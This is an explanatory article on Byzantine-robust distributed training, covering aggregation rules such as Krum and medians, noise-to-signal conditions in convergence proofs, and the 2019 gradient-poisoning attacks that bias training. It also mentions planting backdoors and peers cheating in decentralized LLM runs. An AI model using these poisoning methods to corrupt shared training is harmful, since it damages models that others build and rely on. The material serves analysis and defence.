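# Gradient noise and the fraction of adversaries in convergence proofs for robust distributed learning

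## Training with workers that may send false gradients

Robust distributed learning is the study of how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some may return false results. Researchers also call it Byzantine-robust learning, after the computer-science term for a machine that may misbehave in any way. In ordinary distributed training, each machine estimates how to improve the model, and a central server averages the estimates. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many replacements for the average, usually with a proof that training still converges, which roughly means that the model settles where no small change would improve it much. These proofs tend to require that honest machines' estimates vary little compared with the size of the quantity they estimate, as El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) observed in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*.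 The condition becomes stricter as the number of possible adversaries grows.

### The loss, the gradient and the server

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Here x is the list of parameters and d is how many there are. The loss Q(x) measures how badly the model does with those parameters, averaged over the data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the words that actually come next. Training searches for an x with a low loss.

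The gradient ∇Q(x) is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. As a vector, it points in the direction of steepest increase, so a short step the opposite way lowers the loss. Its norm, ‖∇Q(x)‖, is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm is large where the loss is steep and zero at a minimum.

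Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all the data, which is too much computation to repeat at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a few examples drawn at random. It then replaces x by x − γg, where g is the estimate and the learning rate γ sets the length of the step. The estimate equals the exact gradient on average, but any single estimate is somewhat off.

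Several machines can share this work. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analyses an arrangement in which training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current x to n workers, each worker returns a gradient computed on its own mini-batch, and the server combines the n vectors into one and takes the step. The function that combines the vectors is the aggregation rule. With honest workers, the average is a good choice because independent errors partly cancel.

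One company usually owns all the machines used to train a model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, with no single owner and with peers who could join and leave without approval. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). At least 70 peers took part. On average, 24.4 submitted work each round, and 16.9 of those submissions went into the update. Each peer trained alone for 30 steps and then sent a compressed record of how its parameters had changed, which serves as the gradient. A validator, a program that tests whether a submission lowers the loss on a small sample of data, chose which submissions to include. The peers then downloaded and averaged the chosen submissions, so the server's job was split between the validator and the peers.

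The run pays peers in cryptocurrency tokens, which gives them a reason both to contribute and to cheat. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) lists some ways to cheat: copying another peer's submission before the round closes, or registering several times and uploading the same vector under each name. It also points out that a peer could disrupt the model by sending a single vector of enormous magnitude before the scoring system could demote that peer.

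Runs of this kind are still small. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest ones up to that December had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models, though their scale was growing roughly twentyfold a year. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Each machine held only a slice of the model, so the assumption that a server collects n complete gradients fits this run less well.

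### What the adversary may do

Of the n workers, up to f may be adversarial, and the remaining h = n − f are honest. An adversarial worker may send any vector. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) describes the powers this literature gives adversaries. They know all the data, the server's and workers' programs, and the random numbers the server draws. They can collude, and a different set of workers may be adversarial in each round. Blanchard and colleagues also let them see the honest vectors before choosing their own. An adversary gains no extra power by staying silent, because the server treats a missing vector as a vector of zeros.

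Few real attackers could do all this. Researchers assume such an opponent because a guarantee against it also covers every weaker one, including the hardware faults and corrupted data that *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) lists among the causes of false gradients. However, the guarantee may be pessimistic about unintentional faults.

Two further assumptions favour the defender, namely that the server is honest and that it knows the bound f. Chen and colleagues say that an operator can estimate f from past failures. This is reasonable in a data centre but much less so in an open network, where one person can register as many peers. The payment rule in the 2025 system squares each peer's score, so that one strong peer earns more than several weak ones. This discourages multiple registrations but does not limit f. The same system lets the validator with the most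 tokens at stake pick the list of peers to include, so everyone still has to trust that validator's choice, much as they would have to trust a server.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose the server computes a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the vectors it receives, with no weight equal to zero. Let worker n be adversarial, and let U be any vector it would like the server to use. Blanchard and colleagues prove in one line that it can have its way, by sending

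Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substituting this into the sum cancels everything except U. The ordinary average is the case where every weight is 1/n. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but it would have to know which worker to exclude. Chen and colleagues note that averaging a random subset does not help either, because the adversary knows the random choice.

Suppose a model has one parameter and four honest workers send the gradients 7, 9, 10 and 14, which have a sum of 40 and a mean of 10. To make the server move the model in exactly the wrong direction, a fifth, adversarial worker targets a mean of −10 by sending 5 × (−10) − 40 = −90. The mean of all five gradients is then −10, but the median is 9. If the adversary had sent a million instead, the median would have been 10, and no number it could send would move the median outside the interval from 9 to 10.

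If honest workers send more than half of the numbers, the median always lies between the smallest and largest numbers they send. The adversary can still move the median, but only within that range.

An adversary must know the other workers' vectors to use the formula above. Without them, it could still move the average a long way with one huge vector, but the internet runs guard against this. The 2025 system divides each submission by its own norm before averaging, and Covenant-72B scales submissions relative to their median norm. Scaling limits the length of a false vector but not its direction. It also makes the weight on each vector depend on the vector itself, so the rule is no longer linear and the one-line proof does not apply.

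### Rules that replace the average

The median can be extended to vectors, such as gradients, in more than one way. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies two methods that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the first entries, then of the second entries, and so on. The trimmed mean sorts the values in each coordinate, discards a fixed fraction at each end, and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end removes −90 and 14 and gives about 8.7.

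The geometric median works on whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the received vectors. Minimizing the sum of squared distances instead would give the mean, which is vulnerable because squaring gives remote vectors disproportionate influence. On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, scores each vector it receives by summing the squared distances from that vector to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the vector with the lowest score. With five workers and f = 1, each vector has two neighbours to count. The number 9 has the lowest score, 1 + 4 = 5, while −90 scores more than 19,000, so Krum returns 9.

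Restricting the score to near neighbours prevents an attack by two adversaries working together. If the score counted the distances to all the vectors, one adversary could send a distant vector to pull the centre of the whole group towards it, and the other could send a vector exactly at the displaced centre, which would then be selected.

Ruan, Wang and Liu still counted all of these among the standard rules in April 2026. A server that always outputs zero resists adversaries perfectly, as Yin and colleagues remark, but it learns nothing. A useful rule must also stay close to the average of the honest vectors, and how close it can stay depends on how much those vectors differ from one another.

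### Noise variance and the noise-to-signal ratio

The usual measure of that disagreement is the noise variance σ², the expected squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the true gradient:

σ² = E‖g − ∇Q(x)‖².

This adds up the errors in all d coordinates. In a model with a billion parameters, a variance of one millionth in each coordinate gives σ² = 1,000. The Krum paper writes dσ² for the same total, so its σ² can't be compared directly with the one used here. Many proofs, including those of Ruan and colleagues, treat σ² as an upper bound that holds at every x.

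Whether a given σ² is large depends on the gradient it blurs. The noise-to-signal ratio r is the variance of the honest vectors divided by the squared norm of their mean. If all honest workers draw from the same data, their expected gradient is the true one, and so

r = σ² / ‖∇Q(x)‖².

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this the variance-norm ratio, and some other papers use its square root. Workers with different data compute different gradients even without random noise, and these differences add to the variance. The convergence conditions are mostly limits on r. For example, Krum's guarantee holds only while r is below a threshold that depends on n and f.

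However, r changes during training. Suppose the data consist of the numbers 4 and 6 in equal proportion, and the model is a single number x with loss ½(x − z)² on a data point z. The average loss is lowest at x = 5, and the true gradient is x − 5. A worker that draws one data point sends either x − 4 or x − 6. Both differ from the true gradient by exactly 1, whatever the value of x, so σ² = 1 throughout training.

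| x | True gradient | Honest workers send | σ² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 9 or 11 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 or 1.1 | 1 | 100 |

With a learning rate of 0.5 and exact gradients, each step would halve the distance to the minimum, which multiplies r by four. Seven steps would bring x from 15 to within 0.1 of the minimum. At x = 15, every honest worker's gradient points the right way, and the gradients are nearly equal in size. At x = 5.1, about half of them point the wrong way, although nobody is lying and the workers are as accurate as before. Larger mini-batches help because averaging b examples divides σ² by b. With 100 examples per worker, r at x = 5.1 falls from 100 to 1, but it still rises as x gets closer to 5.

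Convergence proofs describe the shape of the loss with two properties. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, so ‖∇Q(x) − ∇Q(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. It is μ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least μ everywhere and in every direction. It then has a single minimum, and the length of its gradient is at least μ times the distance from that minimum. The example has both properties, with L = μ = 1. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so proofs for them often assume smoothness and show only that the gradient becomes small. Smoothness alone is enough to reproduce the pattern in the table. At a distance δ from a minimum, the gradient's length is at most Lδ, so if the noise variance there is σ², the ratio r is at least σ²/(L²δ²).

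## How adversaries turn random noise into a systematic error

### Why ordinary training survives the noise

The noise-to-signal ratio r grows without limit as training approaches a minimum, yet ordinary stochastic gradient descent can still converge to that minimum. Take the example with the data points 4 and 6 again, with a single honest worker that draws one data point z per step. Let the learning rate at step t be 1/t. Each step replaces x by

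x − (x − z)/t,

which is the usual way to update a running average, so after t steps x equals the mean of the t data points drawn so far. The variance of that mean around 5 is 1/t. After 10,000 steps x is typically about 0.01 from the minimum, where r is about 10,000, and it keeps getting closer.

If every gradient also has a constant error of 0.2, the steps average z − 0.2 instead of z, and x settles at 4.8. This error is a fifth of the size of the noise, but it has the same sign every time, so more steps do not average it out. The average error of an estimate is called its bias.

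The same contrast holds for smooth losses in general. Convergence proofs for SGD usually assume learning rates γₜ whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, as with 1/t. The infinite sum allows the model to move as far as necessary. A steady error shifts the model by an amount proportional to the sum of the γₜ, which is infinite, whereas independent noise adds a random displacement whose variance is proportional to the sum of the γₜ², which is finite. *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proves that the gradient tends to zero, unless the loss decreases without bound, if the noise has mean zero and a variance of at most A(1 + ‖∇Q(x)‖²) for some constant A. This bound still permits a variance of A where the gradient vanishes, so it does not limit r. For non-random errors, the paper's theorem requires the error to shrink in proportion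 to the learning rate.

This conflicts with a remark in the 2020 worker-momentum paper, where El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that the ratio must be low even without adversaries, since "an unbounded variance-norm ratio would prevent convergence". They cite Léon Bottou's 1998 work *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations* for this requirement. But for convex problems, Bottou assumes only that the expected squared length of the update is at most A + B‖x − x*‖², where x* is the minimum. He points out that the variance generally stays positive even at x*, and still proves convergence with probability one.

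Later work has weakened the assumptions further without reintroducing the ratio r. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) traces bounds like Bottou's to papers by Blum in 1954 and Gladyshev in 1965. *Beyond Bounded Variance* (Upadhyay, Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) lets the variance grow with the square of the distance from the starting point and proves convergence for non-convex losses, using a method that normalizes its steps. *Revisiting Stochastic Approximation and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) covers some noise with no finite variance. Where these assumptions limit the variance, they limit how fast it may grow far from the solution, but r becomes infinite near the solution.

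The remark is closer to the truth for a fixed learning rate. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) shows that, on a strongly convex loss, SGD with a fixed rate γ and noise variance σ² is only guaranteed to come within γLσ²/(2μ) of the lowest loss. If the variance falls in proportion to the squared gradient, so that r stays bounded, SGD with a small enough fixed rate converges to the lowest loss, and the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor per step. A bounded ratio therefore speeds up convergence but isn't necessary for it. The later version of the momentum paper, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), describes the need for low variance in its abstract as the main weakness of current defences, which fits the theory better.

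### How far the aggregate may err

Let R be the aggregate, the output of the aggregation rule. How wrong can R be before a step along it stops helping? The answer needs the inner product ⟨u, v⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of two vectors, which is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. For an L-smooth loss and any two points x and y,

Q(y) ≤ Q(x) + ⟨∇Q(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

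The server moves to y = x − γR, which gives

Q(x − γR) ≤ Q(x) − γ⟨∇Q(x), R⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖R‖².

If γ ≤ 1/L, then Lγ² ≤ γ, and the last term is at most (γ/2)‖R‖². Expanding the square shows that ‖R‖² − 2⟨∇Q(x), R⟩ equals ‖R − ∇Q(x)‖² − ‖∇Q(x)‖². Hence

Q(x − γR) ≤ Q(x) − (γ/2)‖∇Q(x)‖² + (γ/2)‖R − ∇Q(x)‖².

The loss is sure to fall if the aggregate's error is shorter than the gradient.

Blanchard and colleagues illustrate the condition by drawing the gradient as an arrow from the origin, with a ball of radius ρ around its tip that contains the aggregate (in their version, its expected value). If ρ is less than ‖∇Q(x)‖, the ball excludes the origin, and every vector in it lies within an angle α < 90° of the gradient, where sin α = ρ/‖∇Q(x)‖. Once the gradient is shorter than ρ, the ball surrounds the origin and includes vectors more than 90° from the gradient.

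Limits on r come from proofs that a rule's output is never further from the gradient than cσ, where c depends on n, f and the rule. The ball of radius cσ around the gradient excludes the origin when cσ < ‖∇Q(x)‖, which is the same as r < 1/c². This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an aggregate equal to three times the gradient is twice the gradient's length away from it, but a short enough step along the aggregate still lowers the loss.

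Applied to single steps, the inequality would also rule out plain SGD, because one noisy gradient often lies outside the ball. The remedy is to average over the randomness. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write R = ∇Q(x) + b + n, where b is the bias and n (here a vector) is noise with mean zero. In expectation n drops out of the inner product and survives only in the term with γ². For γ ≤ 1/L, as *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) proves in a few lines,

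E Q(x − γR) ≤ Q(x) − (γ/2)‖∇Q(x)‖² + (γ/2)‖b‖² + (Lγ²/2) E‖n‖².

Making the step ten times shorter cuts progress tenfold and the harm from noise a hundredfold. With no bias and E‖n‖² = σ², the expected loss falls whenever γ is below 1/(Lr), so a higher ratio r requires a shorter step, but some step always works. The bias term, like the progress term, is proportional to γ, so if the bias is at least as long as the gradient, the bound does not guarantee progress, whatever the step length.

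Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which bias prevents convergence. The loss has slope 1 to the right of x = 1, and a constant error of −2 turns each gradient there into −1. A model that starts to the right of 1 therefore moves away from the minimum forever, whatever the learning rate.

### From honest spread to a wrong median

An average of honest gradients is unbiased, but a robust rule has to discard or discount some of the gradients it receives, and adversaries can influence which honest values it keeps. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two adversaries send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign, so the server raises the parameter x when it should lower it.

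The median has stayed within the honest range, as it always does against a minority, but its error of 0.2 is twice the size of the gradient. The honest spread determines the damage, as the same attack on less scattered values shows:

| Honest values | r | Median with −4 and −2 added | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 2.67 | −0.1 | Moves the wrong way |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0 | Stands still |
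| 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 | Moves the right way, at half speed |

Adversaries can keep the errors of individual rounds from cancelling out. In the example with the data points 4 and 6, suppose three honest workers draw one point each while two adversaries always send large negative numbers. The median is then the smallest honest gradient. It equals x − 6 unless all three workers draw a 4, which happens one time in eight, so on average it is x − 5.75. With learning rates of 1/t, the model converges to 5.75. Without the adversaries, the median of the three honest gradients would err equally often in both directions, and x would converge to 5. The adversaries don't make the error in any round larger than the honest workers' own, but they make the server pick the lower gradient in seven of eight rounds on average.

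The more adversaries there are, the more extreme a value they can force. With 25 workers, the median is the 13th smallest number. If f adversaries send numbers below all the honest ones, the median becomes the (13 − f)th smallest honest number. Twelve adversaries can therefore force the smallest of 13 honest values, while three can only force the tenth smallest of 22, which is close to the middle.

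The smallest of h honest values always lies at least s/√(h − 1) below their mean, where s is their standard deviation. In one dimension, adversaries who are one short of a majority can therefore reverse the median in any round in which r exceeds h − 1. This threshold covers the distribution of honest values least favorable to the adversaries. If 13 honest workers send normally distributed values, the smallest lies on average about 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so an r above roughly 0.36 is enough to reverse the median on average.

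Xie and colleagues state a similar theorem for each coordinate, but they use the standard deviation of the distribution from which the honest values are drawn. Their theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose two honest workers each independently send 1.8 or −0.2 with equal probability. This distribution has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, which meets the theorem's condition for a successful attack by a third worker. But the median of the three values is never below the smaller honest value, which is 0.3 on average, so the third worker cannot make the expected median negative.

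A robust rule can also produce bias with no adversary present. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, consider a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. If the data points z come from this distribution and the loss is ½(x − z)², averaging the gradients moves the model to 1.5, but taking their median over many honest workers moves it to about 1.26, however long training runs. They prove that on some simple convex problems with bounded variance, ordinary distributed SGD converges, while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum miss the optimum with any number of workers, even when all of them are honest. The 2020 remark is therefore partly right, since noise can stop convergence without adversaries, but only if the server uses something other than averaging.

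### Reversed gradients and small shifts

Two 2019 papers, *Fall of Empires* and *A Little Is Enough*, turned these observations into families of attacks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues noticed that in both families, all the adversaries send the same vector, which is an estimate of the true gradient plus a multiple of an attack direction. In *Fall of Empires*, the direction is the negative of the gradient. In *A Little Is Enough*, it is the standard deviation of the honest workers' gradients, computed separately for each coordinate.

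Xie and colleagues note that earlier guarantees bounded the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient, but descent depends on the inner product of the two. In their attack, false workers send −ε times the honest mean, with ε > 0, to make that inner product negative. The best ε depends on the aggregation rule. A large ε works against the median, because the false values only have to lie beyond the honest ones in the direction of the attack. Krum rejects distant vectors, so a short reversed vector is harder for it to reject than the long reversed gradient it withstood in tests by Blanchard and colleagues.

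In another of their examples, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three adversaries all send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, Krum scores each number by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and returns the number with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of each −0.1 are its two copies, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

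The attack works only if some honest workers send values near zero, which requires a high enough r (here about 0.7). If the honest values keep their mean but lie four times closer to it, the smallest is about 0.16. The score of the false value −0.1 then rises to about 0.14, while the best honest score drops below 0.01. Even a false value just below zero would score more than 0.05, so Krum would no longer select one of three identical negative numbers. A larger f helps the attacker because each false vector has f − 1 identical neighbours at distance zero, so only n − 2f − 1 of the n − f − 2 neighbours that Krum counts have to be honest.

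*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) argues that an attacker need not send anything conspicuous. In its attack, false workers send the honest mean shifted by z standard deviations in every coordinate, with z modest enough that each entry looks like one an honest worker might have sent. The shift has length zσ, where σ² is the noise variance summed over all coordinates. Two honest vectors with independent noise are typically about √2 σ apart, while the shifted vector is about √(1 + z²) σ from an honest one. If z is below 1, the false vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, so a rule that selects a central vector may choose it.

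The largest z an attacker can use grows with f. The false value can become the median of a coordinate only if the false values and the honest values further out on the same side together form a majority. When f is just under half of n, one or two such honest values are enough, so the attacker can place the false values far from the mean, but when f is small, many honest values must lie further out, so the attacker can shift the false values only slightly.

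Whether the shift matters depends on r. If the rule returns the shifted vector and the honest mean is close to the true gradient, the error has length about zσ. By the descent inequality, the loss still falls as long as z²r is below 1. Above 1, the shift can outweigh the gradient, but it has its full effect only if it happens to point against the gradient. The attack is therefore less efficient per round than an exact reversal, but it requires less knowledge. When all workers draw from the same data, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data, without seeing any honest worker's vector. Baruch and colleagues also adapt the method to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model give a chosen answer to particular inputs but otherwise work normally.

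The false workers keep this shift in the same direction every round, so it adds up while the honest workers' noise cancels. A shift of this size would be harmless if its direction changed at random. A server that looks at one round at a time has little chance of distinguishing the shift from the noise, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds can be left with a lasting error. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still cites both attack papers as evidence that a robust aggregation rule is not enough by itself.

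## The first convergence condition: Krum's bound on noise

Adversaries can bias the output of a robust rule, so a convergence proof has to limit that bias. In their 2017 proof for Krum, Blanchard and colleagues did this by requiring the noise-to-signal ratio r to stay below a threshold. Avoidable steps in the proof make this threshold stricter than necessary.

### The definition of (α, f)-resilience

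Let the honest workers draw their vectors independently from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g = ∇Q(x), and let G be a random vector with that distribution. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule with output R (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if it meets two conditions whatever the f adversaries send:

(i) ⟨E R, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0.

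(ii) For p = 2, 3 and 4, E‖R‖ᵖ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of G whose orders add up to p.

The moments of G are the expected powers of its length, so for p = 4 the products in clause (ii) include E‖G‖⁴ and E‖G‖² · E‖G‖².

A short step with learning rate γ lowers the loss on average by about γ⟨E R, g⟩, which is at least γ(1 − sin α)‖g‖² by clause (i). The loss is bounded below, so these reductions have a finite sum over the whole run. Since the learning rates add up to infinity, the gradient has to approach zero.

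Clause (ii) limits the length of the steps, which clause (i) does not do because it concerns only the average of R. Suppose the adversaries could occasionally make the server use a huge vector, and equally often its opposite. The two would cancel in E R, but each would move the parameters far away. Clause (ii) rules this out because its bound contains only moments of the honest gradients, which the adversaries cannot raise by sending longer vectors. The second moment controls the γ² term in the descent inequality. The proof needs the third and fourth moments to show that the parameters stay in a bounded region. It tracks (‖x‖² − D)² outside a large ball of radius √D, and because this expression is of fourth degree in x, a single step changes it by terms up to γ⁴‖R‖⁴.

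To establish clause (i), Blanchard and colleagues show that E R lies within some distance ρ of g. The inner product is then at least ‖g‖² − ρ‖g‖, which is clause (i) with sin α = ρ/‖g‖. But clause (i) does not imply the bound on the distance. If g = (1, 0) and E R = (1, 10), clause (i) holds even for α = 0, although E R points 84° away from g. The convergence proof also uses the angle between E R and g to show that the parameters stay bounded. It therefore needs the bound on the distance, although Blanchard and colleagues write that their convergence analysis rests only on (α, f)-resilience.

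A low noise-to-signal ratio r therefore implies resilience, and resilience (with the distance bound) implies convergence, but neither converse holds. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, call resilience the de facto standard but note that it is sufficient, not necessary, for convergence. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, add that a rule may be resilient even where the noise condition fails. They also describe the definition itself as restrictive in a note at the start of their paper.

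### The proof, case by case

Each Krum score is computed from n − f − 2 neighbours. At most f of them are false, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. The proof requires this number to be positive, so n ≥ 2f + 3. It then compares the vector Krum returns with the average of that vector's honest neighbours.

Suppose first that Krum returns an honest vector Vᵢ. Its squared distance to the average of its honest neighbours is at most the average of its squared distances to them. Two independent honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2σ², and the nearest ones are no further away than that on average, so the expected squared distance from Vᵢ to the average of its honest neighbours is at most 2σ². The proof sums this bound over all n − f honest vectors that Krum might return, which gives 2(n − f)σ².

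If Krum returns a false vector B instead, there is no direct bound on B, since the adversary may have put it anywhere. But Krum returns the vector with the lowest score, so B's score is no higher than that of any honest vector Vᵢ. B has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, and the squared distance from B to their average is at most the score of Vᵢ divided by their number.

The score of Vᵢ may include distances to false vectors, which the proof has to replace with distances to honest ones. Of the n − 1 other vectors, n − f − 2 are neighbours of Vᵢ and f + 1 are not. At most f of these non-neighbours are false, so at least one is honest. This honest vector is at least as far from Vᵢ as any neighbour, so its distance from Vᵢ is an upper bound on the distance to every false neighbour.

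Which honest worker plays this part varies from round to round. To cover every possibility, the proof adds up the expected squared distances from Vᵢ to all n − f − 1 other honest vectors. With up to f false neighbours, the expected score of Vᵢ is then at most

2σ² [(n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1)].

Dividing by n − 2f − 2, and multiplying by f because any of the f false vectors might win, gives the contribution of the second case. Together the two cases give ‖E R − g‖² ≤ η²σ², where

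η² = 2 ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ).

Krum satisfies clause (i) if η²σ² < ‖g‖², or equivalently r < 1/η². This is the first ratio condition in the field. Clause (ii) follows from the same inequalities, which show that Krum can select a false vector only if its length is at most a constant times the sum of the lengths of the honest vectors.

### The condition with 51 workers

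With n = 51, Krum's requirement n ≥ 2f + 3 allows up to 24 adversaries.

| f | η² | r must stay below | Batch size relative to f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 0.0098 | 1 |
| 12 | 551 | 0.0018 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 2,858 | 0.00035 | 28 |
| 24 | 31,206 | 0.000032 | 306 |

The required batch size is proportional to η². Going from 12 adversaries to 24 multiplies it by about 57. If a gradient computed on a single example has r = 10, each worker needs more than 5,500 examples per step with 12 adversaries and more than 312,000 with 24. Most of the increase between f = 20 and f = 24 comes from the fraction's denominator, n − 2f − 2, which falls from 9 to 1 while the numerator grows by only a quarter.

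El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that real training runs almost never satisfy this condition. It can also fail by a wide margin when Krum is safe. In the example with the data points 4 and 6, the gradient at x = 15 is 10 and every honest worker sends 9 or 11, so r is 0.01, which is 312 times the limit for 24 adversaries. But at least 14 of the 27 honest workers send the same number. Each of these has at least 13 neighbours at distance zero and needs at most 12 more, at a squared distance of at most 4, so its score is at most 48. There are only 23 other false vectors near any false vector, so at least two of its 25 neighbours are honest. A negative number is more than 9 away from every honest value, so its score exceeds 2 × 81 = 162, and Krum never returns it.

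The noise in this example never exceeds 1, but the theorem must also cover noise with the same variance that is usually tiny and occasionally very large. This difference explains some of the gap between the condition and what Krum can withstand, and much of the rest comes from the proof.

### Where the proof loses ground

The bound is loose mainly because of the step with the honest non-neighbour, which is unnecessary. The neighbours of Vᵢ are by definition the n − f − 2 vectors closest to it, so its score is at most the sum of its squared distances to any n − f − 2 other vectors. If Vᵢ is honest, there are n − f − 1 other honest vectors, so the vectors in this sum can all be honest. The expected score of an honest vector is therefore at most 2(n − f − 2)σ², whatever the adversaries send. With 51 workers, 24 of them adversaries, this is 50σ², while the published argument gives 1,298σ².

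The proof also adds up cases that cannot occur together. Krum returns one vector, but the bound contains a term for each honest vector and each false one. This is why η² is as high as 102 even with no adversaries. The proof could avoid this sum, because the score of the vector Krum selects is never higher than that of honest worker 1.

Besides these losses, the proof has a gap. Its first line assumes that the average of the winner's honest neighbours has expected value g. But the choice of neighbours depends on the values the workers send, so this average can be biased. In a skewed distribution, for instance, the vectors in the densest region have a different mean from the distribution as a whole.

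A shorter argument avoids all three problems. Let C be the vector that Krum returns and m the average of its honest neighbours, of which there are at least n − 2f − 2. The expected value of ‖C − m‖² is at most 2(n − f − 2)σ²/(n − 2f − 2), by the bound on the score. The expected value of ‖m − g‖² is at most (n − f)σ²/(n − 2f − 2), because the squared errors of all honest vectors together have an expected sum of (n − f)σ². Since ‖C − g‖² is at most 2‖C − m‖² + 2‖m − g‖²,

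E‖C − g‖² ≤ [(6(n − f) − 8) / (n − 2f − 2)] σ².

For n = 51, the coefficient is about 6 at f = 0, 9 at f = 12, 20 at f = 20 and 154 at f = 24. Going from 12 adversaries to 24 multiplies the required batch size by 17 instead of 57. The published theorem still holds when f is at least 1, because this coefficient never exceeds η² there. It also holds at f = 0, because the gradient Krum selects then comes from an honest worker and its expected squared error is at most nσ², half the theorem's bound.

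When the fraction of adversaries is fixed, η grows in proportion to n. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether it could be made smaller, and it can. If a quarter of the workers are adversarial, the new coefficient settles near 9 however many workers there are. By contrast, with 12 adversaries, the published η² rises from 551 to about 1,316 when added honest workers bring n from 51 to 510.

### Published thresholds for other rules

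Other rules have conditions of the same form, r < 1/c², with a coefficient c² in place of η². Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, derived coefficients for the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and mean around median, which averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. Guerraoui and colleagues list the coefficients for Bulyan and minimum-diameter averaging. The coefficient for the trimmed mean is in a companion paper, *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). The table gives their values for 51 workers.

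| Rule | Published c² | f = 0 | f = 12 | f = 20 | f = 24 | Workers required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | η² | 102 | 551 | 2,858 | 31,206 | 2f + 3 |
| Bulyan | η² | 102 | 551 | – | – | 4f + 3 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)³/(n − 2f)² | 204 | 325 | 985 | 8,748 | 2f + 1 |
| Mean around median | 10(n − f) | 510 | 390 | 310 | 270 | 2f + 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n − f | 51 | 39 | 31 | 27 | 2f + 1 |
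| Trimmed mean | 2(f + 1)(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.04 | 1.4 | 11 | 150 | 2f + 1 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 8f²/(n − f)² | 0 | 0.76 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2f + 1 |

The median's coefficient falls as adversaries are added, so its condition becomes easier to meet. This odd result comes from how the proof bounds the median's error. The median stays within the honest range, so its squared error in each coordinate is at most the largest among the honest workers. Xie and colleagues bound that maximum by the sum of the squared errors of all n − f honest workers, which has fewer terms when f is larger.

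Adding adversaries cannot make the median safer, because an adversary can always behave like an honest worker. Any bound that holds for 25 adversaries among 51 workers therefore holds for fewer, so the coefficient of 26 for f = 25 is also valid for f = 0, where the published one is 51. Even 26 is far too high without adversaries. If honest values are normally distributed, the median of 51 of them has an expected squared error of about 0.03σ².

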